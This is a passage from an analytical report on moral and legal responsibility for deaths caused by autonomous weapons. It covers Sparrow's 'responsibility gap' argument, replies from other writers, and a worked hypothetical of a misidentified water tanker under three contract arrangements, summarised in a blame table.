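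According to the officials, many people contributed to the failure. An analyst put a note in the wrong place, managers cut the safety teams, leaders demanded a thousand targets in a day, and planners relied on software for a task that nobody had assigned to it. People were clearly to blame for the children's deaths, though it might be unfair to put all the blame on any one of them.

### The responsibility gap

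The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons would cause deaths for which nobody could fairly be blamed, a problem others call a responsibility gap. He started from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the people it kills. He thought we owe this even to our enemies, because killing them without anyone answering for it treats their deaths as unimportant.

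Sparrow then considered three candidates. The programmers might be to blame if they had been careless. But if they had warned the army about the weapon's limits, and the weapon made a choice they could not have predicted, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander who sent the weapon had accepted a risk, but the more the weapon decides for itself, the less its attack reflects his orders. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish something that cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them. He concluded that using the weapons would be wrong.

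His argument depends on a weapon so independent that its attacks are no longer really its commander's. No system in this report clearly meets that description. A commander who sends a munition to attack any radar in a ten-kilometre square may not expect the particular radar it hits, but he chose the square and knew what the munition does there. If he sends it without finding out how often it makes mistakes, he is responsible for taking that risk, just as a driver with faulty brakes is responsible for a crash he did not specifically foresee.

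Simpson and Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) develops this idea by comparing weapons with bridges. Engineers build a bridge to a standard that tolerates a small risk of collapse. If it collapses because the builders fell short of the standard, they are to blame. If the standard was too lax, the officials who set it are to blame. If the standard was reasonable and everyone did their job, a death may be nobody's fault, and it may still have been right to build the bridge. This answers much of Sparrow's worry, provided someone sets a standard. The Pentagon's directive doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so an official could claim afterwards that almost any rate was acceptable.

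Other writers reject the search for a single culprit. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, argues that commanders, political leaders and developers share responsibility because they all shape what the weapon can do. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, considers whether organisations can be blamed as groups. An army or a company can gather information, make decisions and change its procedures, which no single employee can do. Blaming the organisation fits Minab well, where the error lay between two databases. But it is easy to abuse, because an army can accept blame as an institution while every officer keeps his post, which gives the next planner little reason to be more careful.

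*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever a weapon does. This would encourage caution in anyone who expected a real penalty, but it could also punish a general for a fault that a supplier had hidden from him. The agreement would be fairer if it covered only the dangers he knew about or should have investigated.

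More than one person can bear full blame for the same harm. If two guards both leave a gate unlocked, each is fully at fault, and a third careless guard would not lessen the fault of the first two. But a family needs to be compensated only once, so courts often let victims recover everything from one wrongdoer, who can then seek a share from the others. That system breaks down when the government is immune, as Alito complained, and fails completely when the supplier is protected too. By 1988, immunity rules and lenient inquiries had already created much of the responsibility gap that Sparrow feared from future machines.

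### One strike under three contracts

Suppose a US Army unit uses circling munitions to hunt rocket launchers. A model on each munition labels vehicles and gives every label a confidence score. In the developer's tests, the model mistook one water tanker in 40 for a launcher. As a safeguard, the software holds fire on any target with a score below 95 per cent and sends the video to an operator. The model labels a water tanker at a village well a launcher, with a score of 88 per cent. The munition destroys the tanker and kills 12 villagers and an American medic who was vaccinating children.

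Under the first contract, the supplier keeps its safeguard. The software pauses the attack and shows the operator video of people around the vehicle. She approves the attack after four seconds because her commander has told operators to clear every request within five. The safeguard worked, but the commander made it useless, so he bears most of the blame. The operator deserves some blame, but much less, because she was following his instruction. If the medic's family sued the supplier, they would probably lose because the military made the decision to attack. If the software had let the attack through because of a coding error, the supplier would lose *Boyle*'s protection because its product would not have met the specification.

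Under the second contract, the Army orders the supplier in writing to remove the hold, which has delayed attacks on real launchers. The supplier reports the one-in-40 error rate, objects and then complies. The munition attacks the tanker without human approval. The supplier is well protected in an American court, because the government chose the precise change and knew the danger. Its moral position is worse, because it knew what was likely to happen and could have left, although its warning counts in its favour. If it had not reported the error rate, it would probably have lost its legal protection as well.

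The warning also affects the responsibility of the officials who ordered the removal. If munitions without the hold pass 200 different tankers in a month, they should expect about five wrongful attacks. In an area with 500 launchers, these might be about 1 per cent of all attacks. In an area with five launchers, half the attacks would hit tankers. Using the weapon there could well be indiscriminate, and a commander who knew both figures would find it hard to call the result an accident.

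Under the third contract, the first supplier refuses to remove the hold, explains why in a letter and leaves. The Army buys a rival's standard model, which has never had such a hold. The rival has found the same fault with tankers but does not mention it. The first supplier is not responsible for the strike, though someone who accepts the replacement argument might think it should have stayed. The rival faces a serious risk of being held liable, because the Army did not specify the faulty feature and the rival hid the danger. The medic's family could rely on *Hencely* to argue that the government never authorised the fault.

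Even if a refusal does not prevent a strike, the refusal letter can help investigators establish who was responsible, provided they can obtain it. In this case, officials learned from the letter that models of this kind can confuse tankers with launchers, and that a careful company thought a human check was necessary. If they then bought a rival's model without that check, and without testing it on tankers, they would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen the deaths. The letter does not prove that they knew about the fault in the rival's model, because it concerned the first supplier's model.

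| Who answers | Safeguards kept | Safeguards removed at the state's request | Supplier refused and replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The state** | Owes reparation if the hurried approval broke its duty to verify targets | Owes reparation on stronger evidence, because officials knew the error rate | Owes reparation if it failed to check a risk that the refusal letter had described |
| **Commanders and officials** | The commander is to blame for the five-second rule | Those who ordered the removal are to blame, and may be criminally liable if they knew attacks would be indiscriminate | Those who bought and used the untested model are to blame, with criminal guilt depending on what they knew |
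| **The operator** | Shares some blame for approving without looking properly | Had no decision to make | Had no decision to make |
| **The supplier whose model was used** | Probably not liable, unless its software departed from the specification | Probably protected in court, but shares moral blame for complying | Could be liable to the medic's family, and is to blame for hiding the fault |
| **The supplier that refused** | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not responsible for the strike |

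The villagers' families would be in much the same position under all three contracts. They could not sue the US government for a combat decision, and *Koohi* would be an obstacle to suing the supplier, even the one that hid the fault. Their own government might demand reparation, if it wished to and could find a court with jurisdiction. The Pentagon could offer them a condolence payment without admitting fault, but they would have no right to one. The medic's family could not sue the US government either, although they would receive military death benefits. They would have a good chance of taking a company to trial only under the third contract, and its test results might become public at that trial.
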